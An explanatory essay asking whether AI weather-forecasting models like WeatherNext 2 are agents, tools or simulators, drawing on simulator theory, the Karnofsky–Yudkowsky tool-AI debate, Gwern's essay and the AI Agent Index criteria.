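# Does a trained weather-forecasting model simulate agency? Criteria for agents, tools and simulators

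## The question and the kind of model it concerns

AI weather models are neural networks that forecast the weather from patterns in past weather records. Traditional forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The networks considered here contain no such equations. Each is a large function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function turns the recorded weather at one moment into something close to the recorded weather a few hours later. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that AI models are now more accurate than traditional ones on many measures, and run faster and more cheaply.

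Such models also bear on the question, in the theory of agency, of what sort of thing a trained network is. Answers often use the terms "agent", "tool" and "simulator". An agent is a system whose behaviour is directed at outcomes. A tool is a system characterised by what it lets a user do. A simulator is a system that reproduces the rules by which some other process changes from one state to the next. These initial definitions all have rivals, and one system can meet two or all three of them.

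The weather model came into this debate in 2025 as a contrasting case. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a series of posts on the forum LessWrong about what it means to think of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, as tools, agents or simulators. One argument in the discussion around that series was that a network that reproduces human text will also reproduce goal-seeking behaviour, because the people who write text pursue goals. By the same reasoning, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) trained on weather data would simulate weather systems, which have no goals to reproduce.

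It is hard to tell whether a language model is an agent or only simulates agents, because so much of its training text is goal-seeking that it will produce such text in either case. A participant in the same discussion therefore suggested testing whether a network trained on data from a source without goals, such as the weather, behaves like an agent. If it did, the agency would have to come from something other than the data. The participant doubted that anyone seriously expected this result.

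The suggestion mentioned a weather "LLM" from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but DeepMind's weather models are not language models. They take in and put out grids of physical quantities such as temperature and wind speed. The word "transformer" does fit. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the network behind DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, which has a transformer at its centre. Nvidia's ATLAS model, described in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026), is built from a transformer design first popular for generating images. The error about language models doesn't weaken the argument. A network never trained on text is, if anything, a cleaner test, because nobody can trace its behaviour to characters in books or on websites.

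### Where the training data come from

Weather stations, ships, buoys and satellites measure only some atmospheric quantities in some places, and ground coverage is poor in regions such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Forecasting centres fill the gaps with data assimilation. A physical model makes a short forecast of the atmosphere's current state, and the assimilation procedure corrects it with the latest observations. The result, called an analysis, gives a value for every variable at every point of a grid, including points where there was no instrument.

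A reanalysis applies the procedure to past decades, using one version of the physical model throughout so that the years are comparable. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Ars Technica's *Update to Google’s AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026) reasonably describes a reanalysis as a sort of model in its own right, since the "recorded weather" in the training set is a physical model's best reconstruction, adjusted towards the measurements. This reconstruction has errors, notably in rainfall and surface temperature, and Rasp and colleagues point out that a network trained only on analyses inherits them.

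### How training works

WeatherNext 2, which Google released in 2025, will serve as the running case. Its successor keeps the same basic design.

In the version that Alet and colleagues describe in their paper, each state of the atmosphere consists of six variables at 13 heights (strictly, 13 levels of air pressure) and six more at the surface, for every point on a grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree. That makes 84 numbers at each of about a million points. The released model also takes in and predicts the wind 100 metres above the ground, which adds two more. The network receives two such states, six hours apart, and puts out a third, for six hours later. In the paper's notation, where $X^t$ is the state at step $t$ and a forecast has $T$ steps, the model rests on this assumption:

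$$p(X^{1:T}\mid X^0, X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(X^t\mid X^{t-2},X^{t-1})$$

The left side is the probability of a sequence of future weather states, given the two latest states. The right side breaks that probability into single steps, each of which depends on just the two states before it. The network therefore only has to draw a plausible next state.

The model samples the next state because the two input states don't fully determine it. They omit small-scale processes and contain errors from the analysis, so the same pair of grids could lead to different weather. To represent this uncertainty, the network also receives 32 random numbers at each step, and different numbers give different next states.

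Training repeats a short cycle. The software takes two successive states from the archive and runs the network twice on them with different random numbers. It compares both outputs with the state that the archive holds for six hours later, and computes the loss, the number that training reduces. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single quantity, say the temperature at one grid point, with forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a recorded value $y$, the loss is

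$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

This is a two-sample version of the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure in forecasting. Suppose the recorded temperature is 15 degrees. Two forecasts of 17 give a loss of 2. Forecasts of 16 and 18 have the same average error, but their spread lowers the loss to 1. One forecast on each side of 15 gives a loss of zero, however far apart the two are. On average, the loss is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty. A network that scattered its forecasts more widely would often put both far out on the same side, and over many cases the added loss would outweigh the gains.

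The full loss is a weighted average of this score over all variables, heights and places. It has no term for whether the weather is good or bad, so a forecast that matches the archive counts as a success whether it shows a hurricane or a calm afternoon.

The last stages of training also include longer forecasts. The software feeds the network's output back in as input for up to eight steps, or two days, and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the steps. Alet and colleagues found this helpful but not essential. The main training uses ERA5. A shorter final phase uses the analyses that ECMWF produces for its daily forecasts, because ERA5 is not available in real time and a working model has to start from data that are.

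### How the finished model produces a forecast

After training, the model is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. To make a forecast, an operator supplies the two latest analyses. The model produces the state six hours ahead, then uses that state as part of its next input, and the process repeats. Meteorologists call this a rollout. A 15-day rollout has 60 steps and takes a little under a minute on a single specialised chip.

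From the third step of a rollout onwards, both input states are the model's own outputs rather than recorded weather. Kossaifi and colleagues explain that these outputs only approximately resemble the states the network was trained on, so errors may compound with each step. Their own model stayed stable for the full 60 steps.

The random numbers change from run to run, so rollouts from the same starting point give different futures, which together form an ensemble. Google's specifications for WeatherNext 2 list a default of 64 members, 16 from each of four separately trained networks. Using four networks also reflects uncertainty about whether training found the right function. If it rains in Lisbon on Thursday in 16 of the 64 members, the forecast is a 25 per cent chance of rain.

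WeatherNext 3, which followed in 2026, changes the inputs and targets more than the procedure. It still forecasts in six-hour steps and trains on the same kind of score. Analyses are six to twelve hours old by the time they are available, so the model also takes in hourly satellite images and starts a new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues also trained it on weather station readings and satellite-based rainfall estimates, which makes it less dependent on the physical model behind the analyses. They used a historical storm database to train it to predict the existence, position and strength of tropical cyclones, so cyclones appear in its training data as labelled items as well as patterns in the wind and pressure fields.

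### What people use the forecasts for

These models are now used outside research. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced that the model would supply weather information in Search, Maps and the Gemini app. It also forecasts wind at turbine height and sunlight at ground level, which lets grid operators estimate wind and solar output and match it to demand. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), published a month earlier, cyclone forecasts from an earlier WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. Google DeepMind has made that model open source. ECMWF also runs its own AI ensemble.

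Despite these uses, Google calls WeatherNext 3 experimental in its documentation and tells users never to rely on it as their only source where life and property are at stake. National weather services still issue the official warnings.

### Four candidates for the agent

"Is the weather model an agent?" has no single subject, because at least four different things could be meant by it.

The frozen model is a function that takes two weather states and some random numbers and returns the next state. It keeps nothing from one forecast to the next, and it does not change when a forecast turns out to be wrong.

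The model and its training process together form a larger system that changes in response to error, and the loss falls as training goes on. Someone who says that a weather model "tries" to be accurate may well mean this larger system. Its boundary is hard to draw, though, because some of whatever direction the training process has comes from people's choices. Alet and colleagues halved the weight of one group of variables in the loss when larger versions of their network began to fit the training data too closely. Rasp and colleagues extended the training data to 30 June 2026 so that WeatherNext 3 would learn from a new version of ECMWF's physical model.

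The model is also part of a wider system, along with the services that supply its inputs and the people and software that act on its output. This system contains agents under any account of agency. For example, a grid operator who reads a wind forecast and orders extra generation for the evening is pursuing an outcome. This doesn't settle whether the model adds any agency to what the operator already has.

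The last candidate is the atmosphere. The claim that weather is not agentic is about air and water, and it applies to a network only by inference.

A claim about one of these may not hold for another. Training lowers a loss, but that does not mean the frozen model lowers anything. The network also does not acquire the goals of the operator who consults it. The argument from the LessWrong discussion is that the frozen model has no goals because the atmosphere it copies has none. This argument needs the further premise that training a network to reproduce a process does not itself give the network goals. That may well be true of weather models, but it does not follow from the atmosphere's lack of goals.

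### Being an agent and simulating one

"Simulating agency" combines two questions, whether a model reproduces the behavior of agents and whether it is an agent itself. Suppose one network learns to imitate the recorded chess moves of grandmasters, and another learns by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs lead to higher reward, with winning as the reward. Both will play strong chess and look as if they want to win. In a position where a grandmaster would probably blunder, however, the imitator should blunder too, while the other network should play the best move it can find. The network trained to win is therefore a much better candidate for being an agent than the imitator, which reproduces agents' behavior.

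A weather model is an agent if it directs its own behaviour at some outcome, and it simulates agency if its forecasts reproduce agents that exist in what it models. A cyclone in a forecast is a simulacrum, a thing that appears within a simulation. It forms, moves and decays over the steps of a rollout. Whether the cyclone is an agent is a separate question from whether the network that produced it is one, and most people would say the cyclone is not. But the atmosphere also carries the effects of people, who burn fuel and clear forests, so whether the model simulates agency depends partly on what has affected the records.

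Whether a network reproduces agents and whether it is an agent are separate questions. A network might reproduce agents without being one, as the chess imitator arguably does. It might also be an agent even though its training data contain none. The experiment suggested on LessWrong would test for this second possibility.

WeatherNext 2 has some claim to each of the three labels. It is a tool because grid operators and people planning a weekend can use its forecasts. The product formula above is a rule for getting from one state of the atmosphere to the next, which is close to the definition of a simulator. Whether the model is an agent is harder to decide, because that depends on what counts as being directed at an outcome. It might be enough that an observer can predict the model well by assigning it the goal of accuracy. A stricter standard would require such a goal to play a part in producing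 the forecast.

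## The view that the model simulates whatever produced its data

A 2022 essay on LessWrong introduced simulator theory to make sense of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. Depending on the opening it received, GPT could continue a story as a smuggler with a plan or as the customs officer trying to stop him. According to the essay, training on prediction produces a rule for continuing sequences. On this view, someone who repeatedly samples a next word from GPT and adds it to the text is running a simulation, in which the text is the state and GPT is the rule by which the state changes.

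The same rule can apply to one character with a goal, several characters with conflicting goals, or things with no goals, much as the laws of physics apply to both people and rocks. In WillPetillo and colleagues' summary of the theory, language models generate text without goals of their own, and the appearance of agency comes from the characters that emerge in the text. The theory is not specific to text, however. The essay used "simulator" for any model that learns by predicting some parts of its data from others, and it mentioned the weather as something without agency that a good predictor could predict.

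### Why prediction should not produce an agent

The case against calling such a model an agent begins with its training, which scores each output by comparing it directly with the record. The output's later effects don't change the score, so training doesn't reward outputs for being means to something else. By contrast, a chess program that learns by reinforcement gets credit for the result of a whole game, so a quiet move on turn 10 can be rewarded because of a win on turn 40.

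Proponents also argue that an agent that wanted to predict accurately would presumably steer towards things that are easy to predict, try to become a better predictor, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Some networks do learn to avoid hard cases. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. One generator of anime characters always hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw and it was free to choose the pose. A weather model with the same freedom might fill its forecasts with calm, sunny days. WeatherNext 2 doesn't have this freedom. The archive supplies both the starting states and the states to match, so a forecast of calm scores badly if a hurricane formed on that date.

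An agent inside WeatherNext 2 that wanted only to forecast accurately, which is what the loss measures, would never do anything that a plain rule would not do. Proponents of the simulator view compare positing such an agent to calling physics an agent that wants to obey the laws of physics. The idea also fits well with what WillPetillo and colleagues call an epicycle, a change to a theory that adds complexity and explains evidence only after the fact, without new predictions to test. The term comes from the extra circles that astronomers added to the planets' orbits to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe.

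The argument from training needs a qualification for WeatherNext 2, though. It originally relied on GPT never continuing from its own output in basic training. WeatherNext 2 does continue from its own output in the last stages of training, so the state it produces for six hours ahead affects its score at twelve hours. If slightly smoothing the earlier state made the later one more accurate, training would favour smoothing. This is a faint version of doing one thing for the sake of another. But it extends only two days ahead, and the network can't change the archived weather it has to match. A developer could also leave out this part of training, since it isn't essential.

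### The rule and the storm

The essay's central distinction is between the simulator, which is the rule, and its simulacra, which are the things that change according to the rule. Suppose one of WeatherNext 2's four networks produces its 16 forecasts from analyses that show a weak disturbance over the tropical Atlantic. In some forecasts the disturbance becomes a hurricane and hits Florida. In others it turns north and dissipates over cold water, or never develops at all. Each storm has a position, a strength and a lifespan, but the network has none of these, and its weights don't change as the storms form and disappear. Similarly, in the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules, patterns called gliders move across the grid while the rules stay the same.

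Distinguishing the rule a network has learned from the storms it generates prevents the common mistake of attributing the storms' properties to the network. When a student fails a physics exam, we don't attribute the student's ignorance to the laws of physics, which also govern the students who pass. Likewise, "heading for Miami" can describe a forecast hurricane without describing the network. The distinction also affects how to interpret errors. If storms drift too far west in hundreds of forecasts, the forecaster has learned something about the rule. One stray storm in one forecast may reflect only the random numbers used for that run.

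Even if a storm had goals, the network simulating it would not thereby have any, since the same network could equally well simulate a storm with the opposite goals. But the distinction between simulator and simulacra also undermines the argument that a weather model has no goals because storms have none, since a simulator doesn't inherit the absence of a property from its simulacra any more than it inherits the property.

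### Three definitions, applied to the model

An earlier post in the series by WillPetillo and colleagues defines agents, tools and simulators in terms of compression, which means finding a short description of something that still predicts it well. An agent is an entity whose behaviour can be compressed into its consequences. For example, "It will win" is a good short description of a strong chess program, even for someone who can't foresee a single move. A tool is an entity whose nature can be compressed into its affordances, meaning what it lets an agent do, and a simulator is one whose nature can be compressed into the patterns of the system it models. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) similarly treats attributing agency as a compression that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context.

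The definition of an agent is too broad on its own. A stream takes a complicated path that can be summarized by its outcome, which is that the water ends up lower. But water does nothing as a means to something else, so it doesn't flow up a ridge to reach a deeper valley on the other side. The post's term for what water lacks is instrumentality, and on this account that lack is enough to rule water out as an agent.

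The table sets out these more specific criteria for each label and how WeatherNext 2 does on them.

| Label | Criterion | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Outcomes sum up its behaviour | Partly. "It matches the weather" sums up its forecasts, but only for someone who knows what the weather will be |
| Agent | A complex mechanism produces the behaviour | Yes |
| Agent | It does some things as means to others | No, apart from the faint effect of multi-step training |
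| Tool | It offers affordances to an agent | Yes |
| Tool | The user's actions wholly determine what it does | Partly. The operator chooses the starting states, and random numbers also affect the result |
| Tool | The user has detailed control | No. An operator can't order rain for Lisbon |
| Simulator | Rules for changing the current state describe it best | Yes |
| Simulator | It models a process that generates new states | Yes |
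| Simulator | It needs neither a goal nor an operator | Mostly. An operator starts each forecast, which then runs by itself |
| Simulator | It can behave like an agent or a tool if the modelled system contains one | Open. This depends on whether atmospheric data contain agents |

The model's partial score on outcomes doesn't rule out agency, because people don't fully meet that criterion either. Nobody can compress all of a person's behaviour into its consequences, which, according to the post, makes humans an impure case of agency. The judgement must therefore depend mainly on instrumentality, and WeatherNext 2 has almost none.

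The result on control is more surprising. The post describes a trade-off in which a tool becomes more agentic as its user gives up detailed control. A spreadsheet does exactly what its formulas specify. An AI financial assistant might receive only a broad instruction to earn good returns at moderate risk, and then decide on the investments itself. WeatherNext 2 gives its user less control over the content of its output than a spreadsheet does, but it is hard to see this as a sign of agency. The user can't choose the weather in the forecast because the forecast is supposed to match the weather outside. Low control indicates agency only when the user has handed over a decision, and a forecast user has not. (How far any tool depends on having a user is a question for the tool view.)

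The 2022 essay lists six features that GPT shares with other learned simulators. WeatherNext 2 clearly has five of them. Its training data need no separate labels, it produces rollouts, it is distinct from the storms it simulates, its outputs are partly random, and it treats its input as incomplete evidence about the atmosphere. A traditional weather model lacks the last of these five because it advances the state it is given using fixed equations.

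It is less certain that WeatherNext 2 has the remaining feature, which is that training pushes the model towards the true transition probabilities of its source. Its loss scores each quantity at each place separately. Suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same temperature, which is equally likely to be 10 or 20 degrees. A network that drew the two temperatures independently would make one town warm and the other cold half the time, though their real temperatures never differ. Yet its average loss for that step would be the same as if it had drawn one temperature for both towns.

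The loss for a single step therefore doesn't reward the network for getting the whole map right, but two other things help it do so. The 32 random numbers affect the entire map at once, and they are far too few to vary a million points independently. The multi-step training also penalises impossible maps indirectly, since they make poor starting points for the next step. If WeatherNext 2 does learn the atmosphere's transition rule, that is partly because of its design and not only because it learned by prediction.

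### From a source without agents to a model without them

The LessWrong argument infers that the model lacks goals because the weather lacks them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, shows that this inference needs another premise. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, but the series treats it as close to a pure agent because its training rewarded it for winning. A network that imitates grandmasters gets whatever agency it has from their moves, while AlphaZero's comes from the reward. A lack of agents in the data rules out only copied agency. The argument therefore also has to assume that a network that learns only to predict gains agency only by copying it.

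Taken literally, that premise is false, because predicting a process can require abilities that the process itself lacks. For example, a web page might list the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a network has to factorise each product to predict the primes that follow, which is much harder. Weather models face a milder version. WeatherNext 2 has to estimate what the atmosphere will do next from grids that contain errors and leave out individual clouds, so it makes inferences that have no counterpart in the atmosphere itself.

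Making inferences is different from having goals, but the best way to infer something might involve a search, such as generating several candidate states and keeping the most plausible. Proponents of the simulator view accept that scoring a network on one output at a time could still encourage goal-like processing inside it, aimed at that one output. They also consider a network a simulator only to the extent that its inner workings serve prediction and have not acquired some other objective.

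The inference is therefore probably correct, but not proven. The weather contains no agents for the network to imitate, and training rewards planning ahead very little. However, goals could still arise as a by-product of learning to predict.

Because the network learns from a reanalysis, "whatever produced the data" includes ECMWF's physical model as well as the atmosphere. If the network simulates its source, it should inherit the reanalysis's errors, and it does. WillPetillo and colleagues argue that small, testable predictions like this one can support a theory's larger claims. Here the support is weak, because anyone who thinks of training as fitting a curve to data would have made the same prediction without any view about goals.

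### Whether accurate prediction requires simulation

In the comments on the 2022 essay, a critic objected that a network can achieve a low loss without simulating its source. A network could predict its training text perfectly by reproducing the entire Earth, including the people writing that text, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, and no language model does anything of the kind. To the critic, a simulator learns how a system changes from one moment to the next, then applies this repeatedly until it reaches the time in question. Much of what language models do looks more like ordinary problem-solving. In the list of primes, for example, the author knew the primes before the product, but the network is given the product first, so retracing the author's steps would not help it.

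Defenders replied that the critic had misread the theory as a claim about the inside of the network. On their reading, the simulation is the text as it grows word by word. The network supplies the rule for each step, and the theory has almost nothing to say about how it does so. One defender explained this with a weather model. A traditional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how they interact, which this defender called emulation. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, learns regularities in how the weather behaves and reuses them, which the defender called simulation. Simulator theory would then be the claim that language models predict text in the way that GraphCast predicts weather. (Meteorologists tend to use the words the other way round. They call the traditional model a simulation and the learned one an emulator.)

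The critic found this reading too weak to be useful because almost any system that works in repeated steps would count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, which looks ahead through a series of board positions. A defender answered that predictors are more flexible, since they continue whatever they receive. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero will play the moves it rates most highly rather than continue in Carlsen's style. WeatherNext 2 does differ from AlphaZero in this way. An operator could start it from the analyses for the eve of a famous storm, or from the same analyses with the storm edited out, and it would continue either one, though the result may not be realistic if the edited state is unlike anything in the archive.

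The objection is weaker for weather models than for language models, because weather models come much closer to the critic's definition of a simulator. The archive is in chronological order, so it has no equivalent of the list of primes. Each step covers six hours of atmospheric time, so the model has to forecast Wednesday's weather before Thursday's.

It is less clear what the network does within a single step. A traditional model crosses those six hours in many short increments of physics. The network might do something comparable, or it might only match patterns. Experiments on what weather models learn bear on this question. The difference would show up in a warmer climate, where patterns from past decades could fail but the laws of motion would still hold. It matters less for agency, since neither method obviously requires a goal.

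### Simulated storms and simulated choices

Even a perfect simulation may lack properties of the thing it simulates. Daniel Dennett, discussing in 1978 whether a computer could feel pain, remarked that nobody faults a simulated hurricane for not getting people wet. Two years later, John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because simulating understanding doesn't produce it any more than simulating a rainstorm drenches anyone.

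A hurricane in a WeatherNext 2 forecast consists of numbers for wind, pressure and humidity, so it isn't wet. But simulation does preserve some properties. A simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, and a simulated chess player's moves can beat a real opponent if someone plays them on a board. Dennett replied to Searle roughly along these lines, arguing that the product of a brain is control of a body, and that a simulated controller connected to a body would really control it.

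If an agent is a system whose behaviour is directed at outcomes, simulating an agent seems to produce a real one, just as simulating arithmetic produces real arithmetic. Simulating rain, by contrast, makes nothing wet. Suppose a language model simulates a swindler, and software sends the swindler's emails to real people, who lose real money. Searle could still maintain that there are no real desires behind the emails. Whether this matters depends on whether agency lies in the behaviour or in what produces it.

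A simulated choice can have real effects because a person or a program can carry it out. A hurricane makes no choices, so a forecast hurricane has none to carry out. If a power company connected WeatherNext 2 directly to its wind turbines, so that a forecast of hurricane-force winds shut them down, the forecast would have real effects, just as the swindler's emails do. The company would be trying to protect the blades, but the simulated hurricane would not be trying to stop the turbines and, on the simulator view, neither would the network.

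## The view that the model is a tool

In the wind turbine example, the power company has a purpose and uses WeatherNext 2 to pursue it. On the tool view, this is the most important fact about the model, and questions about what it simulates or wants are secondary.

### Software that displays its results

The best-known version of the view comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His example of a tool was Google Maps. As he understood it, the software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the one that scores best. A driver who dislikes the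 route can change the settings or ignore the advice. No single quantity drives everything the software does, so there is no reason for it to trick the driver into accepting a route.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as sharing a first step, in which they calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the action's likely results and the alternatives. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, could work as either. It acted as an agent when it answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its top candidate answers with a score for each. A tool in this sense may misinterpret a question and put the wrong answer first, but there is no reason to expect it to deliberately deceive anyone.

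WeatherNext 2 fits this description even better than Google Maps does. Google Maps ranks routes by how well they suit a driver, but WeatherNext 2 produces 64 possible futures without marking any as better than another. The loss plays no part in making a forecast, since calculating it would require weather that hasn't happened yet. The network also works only from the starting conditions it is given and can't collect better ones. According to Google's documentation, customers can supply their own starting conditions and choose how far ahead to forecast and how many members to run.

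The network doesn't produce a user-friendly summary. A default run produces more than 300 billion numbers, and other software has to turn them into a rain icon or a map of wind speeds. Karnofsky specified that by Google Maps he meant the complete package, including the display. The equivalent here is the whole forecasting service, and the frozen model is one component of it.

### Whether tools will remain tools

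Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky the same year. The 2023 LessWrong discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises two of his claims: that tool AI is harder to build than it sounds, and that it is not obvious that advanced AI should or will develop that way.

The first claim is about showing results to a user. The instruction "just display the plan" is too vague for a program, which needs a precise rule for what to display. If the rule is to give the user the most accurate beliefs possible, the program will choose its outputs for their effect on the user, which looks a lot like pursuing a goal. Users also can't always check what they see. For example, a chess program's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of possible continuations.

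This is not much of a problem for WeatherNext 2, because its loss compares forecasts with the archive and does not involve the user. It could be a problem for a service built around the model. If a company trained a weather app to maximise how often people open it, the app might learn to emphasise the most alarming of the 64 members, even though the underlying network would be the same. Forecasts can also be tested in a way that plans for reorganising a company rarely can. Nobody can follow the network's calculation from two analyses to a hurricane in Florida, but within days people can see whether the hurricane arrives. Google also lets customers generate forecasts for past dates, back to January 2024, to compare with what happened.

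Yudkowsky supported the second claim by pointing out that most software runs without any human input on its decisions. A car's stability control, for example, brakes a wheel without waiting for the driver to agree. Whether a program waits for a person's input depends on whether that input is worth the delay. By this reasoning, people should keep making decisions such as whether to evacuate a city, while software takes over routine ones, such as when to heat an office before a cold morning.

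Karnofsky also quoted Yudkowsky's earlier argument that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including what information to seek. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it didn't address how ordinary software works. WeatherNext 2 supports his view, because it performs the same sequence of operations on every pair of grids and so doesn't have to decide how to proceed.

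The essayist Gwern Branwen went further than Yudkowsky. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argued that systems that act for themselves will displace systems that only advise, for two reasons. One is economic. If human review takes half the time of a trading decision, better software can't make the whole process more than twice as fast. This limit is more noticeable with AI weather models, which produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute. If a manager then considers the forecast for an hour, that hour is almost all of the delay. People also tend to want the outcome more than the advice. Grid operators, for example, want to keep the power on. Gwern's argument implies that software that reads a wind forecast and buys reserve power will replace software that only displays the forecast.

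Gwern's other reason is that agents should be better even at prediction. A system that can choose its data, or how long to spend on a problem, can learn more efficiently than one that takes what it is given. An agent can also always refrain from acting, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. If Gwern is right, a forecasting system that chose its own observations should beat one that waited for the next analysis.

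The strength of this argument depends on what counts as an action. Gwern's list of useful actions includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. WeatherNext 2 uses a transformer, which is built on attention, so it "acts" in this sense whenever it runs. But giving more weight to a low-pressure system near Iceland changes nothing outside the calculation. If weighting inputs is enough for agency, agency is common and not very interesting.

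In the 2023 discussion, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could. Weather models haven't changed in this way. WeatherNext 3 still learns by comparing its forecasts with records and doesn't choose its own inputs. If Gwern is right about forecasting, the evidence so far is more likely to be in the software that uses the models than in the models.

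Another LessWrong post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a tool might even recommend being made into an agent. A capable tool asked for the best plan to reach a goal would consider all its owner's resources, including itself, and the best plan might be to let the tool act. This can't happen with WeatherNext 2, which doesn't produce plans.

### A tool is a tool for someone

*Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, the post by WillPetillo and colleagues that supplied the three definitions in terms of compression, uses the word "tool" differently. It notes that its definition describes a relationship between a thing and its user, not the thing itself. A donkey is a tool from the farmer's point of view, but it is also an animal with its own drives.

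A tool seems to need only a possible user. If WeatherNext 2 produced a forecast overnight and nobody opened it, the forecast would still be useful to people, just as a hammer in a locked drawer is. But this requirement is very weak, since people can find a use for almost anything, including a stone that holds a door open. WeatherNext 2 is a tool in this sense, but we learn very little about how it works by calling it one.

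Karnofsky's sense of the word is more informative, because it concerns what software does with its results. The donkey would not be a tool in his sense, since it acts on drives of its own. If WeatherNext 2 is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, it isn't an agent, but if it is a tool only in the way the donkey is, it might also be an agent. Someone who argues that the network can't be an agent because grid operators use it has confused the two senses.

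A tool can also be a simulator. A forecast is useful to a grid operator because it resembles what the atmosphere will do. WillPetillo and colleagues consider a definition that would make every simulator a tool. A simulation has to represent something else, so water isn't a simulation of anything, even though it follows the laws of fluid dynamics. If representing something also requires an observer, then simulators are tools by definition. They set this definition aside because they are interested in what simulators are like in themselves.

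WeatherNext 2 may also have users that are not people. Google offers it on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where companies build AI agents. A delivery firm could build an agent there to manage its lorries. The agent might request a five-day forecast, find heavy snow on a mountain pass in 40 of the 64 members, and send the lorries another way. The agent, itself a tool of the firm, would be using WeatherNext 2 as a tool.

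In this example, the network does the same calculation that it would do for a human meteorologist. The delivery agent compares the roads and chooses between them, while WeatherNext 2 has no information about roads. By Karnofsky's test, the network combined with a display is a tool, but the network combined with the delivery agent is part of an agent, so the classification depends entirely on what surrounds the network.

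Karnofsky thought it reassuring that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action and replace the action with a display. But programmers can replace the display with an action just as easily, as several commenters on the LessWrong post objected. One observed that anyone with the technology for an advanced tool would also have the technology for an advanced agent.

### The criteria of the AI Agent Index

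Researchers who study commercial AI agents need practical criteria for choosing which products to include. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) proposed four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to select 67 systems for a public database.

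*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to type queries, choose papers and take notes, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. WeatherNext 2 seems to score highly here, because its developers set the goal of matching the archive and left the method to training. A traditional weather model would score much lower, since people wrote its equations. But it would be odd if learning the weather from data made a forecaster more of an agent than calculating it from physics. The result changes if the goal has to come from the operator, who gives the model two grids and no goal. The model can't take on even a simple goal, such as finding a dry Saturday for a wedding.

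*Directness of impact* is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. WeatherNext 2 has no direct impact by itself but would have a large one if it were connected to the turbines, so this characteristic depends more on the installation than on the model. Chan and colleagues also deny that direct impact is enough for agency. They point out that many factory robots work without supervision but affect only the product they are making, and so are autonomous without having agency. A weather model that only switches turbines off is much like one of these robots.

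*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. WeatherNext 2 easily meets this criterion because its developers trained it to reduce a number, but a spam filter and almost every other trained network meet it too. Formal measures of goal-directedness distinguish better between systems. They belong to the view that an agent is any system whose behavior is best predicted from its goals.

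Whether WeatherNext 2 has the remaining characteristic, *long-term planning*, depends on the definition. The 2023 version covers making decisions that depend on one another over time to achieve a goal "and/or" making predictions over a long time horizon. A 15-day forecast arguably qualifies. Casper and colleagues changed the definition to reasoning about how to approach a problem, constructing a plan and executing it step by step. WeatherNext 2 doesn't do this. A rollout has 60 steps, but the network doesn't choose any step to bring about a later one. The later definition is closer to what people normally mean by planning.

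WeatherNext 2 has at least some of every characteristic in the 2023 wording except directness of impact, and connecting it directly to the turbines would add that. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which makes this result less strange. They also chose the word partly to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. A network that learned for itself how storms move is a reasonable example of incomplete control, whether or not it has goals.

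The Index itself would leave WeatherNext 2 out. It covers systems and not the models inside them, and it excludes systems that can't do a wide range of tasks. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, made the criteria stricter still and included only 30 products. Each had to meet four requirements for agency:

- autonomy, meaning that it can do most of a task and make consequential decisions without constant input from the user
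- goal complexity, which in practice means that it can reliably make at least three calls to other software by itself
- interaction with its environment, including the ability to change things on a computer and to choose which tools to use
- generality, meaning that it can adapt to new tasks and to vague instructions.

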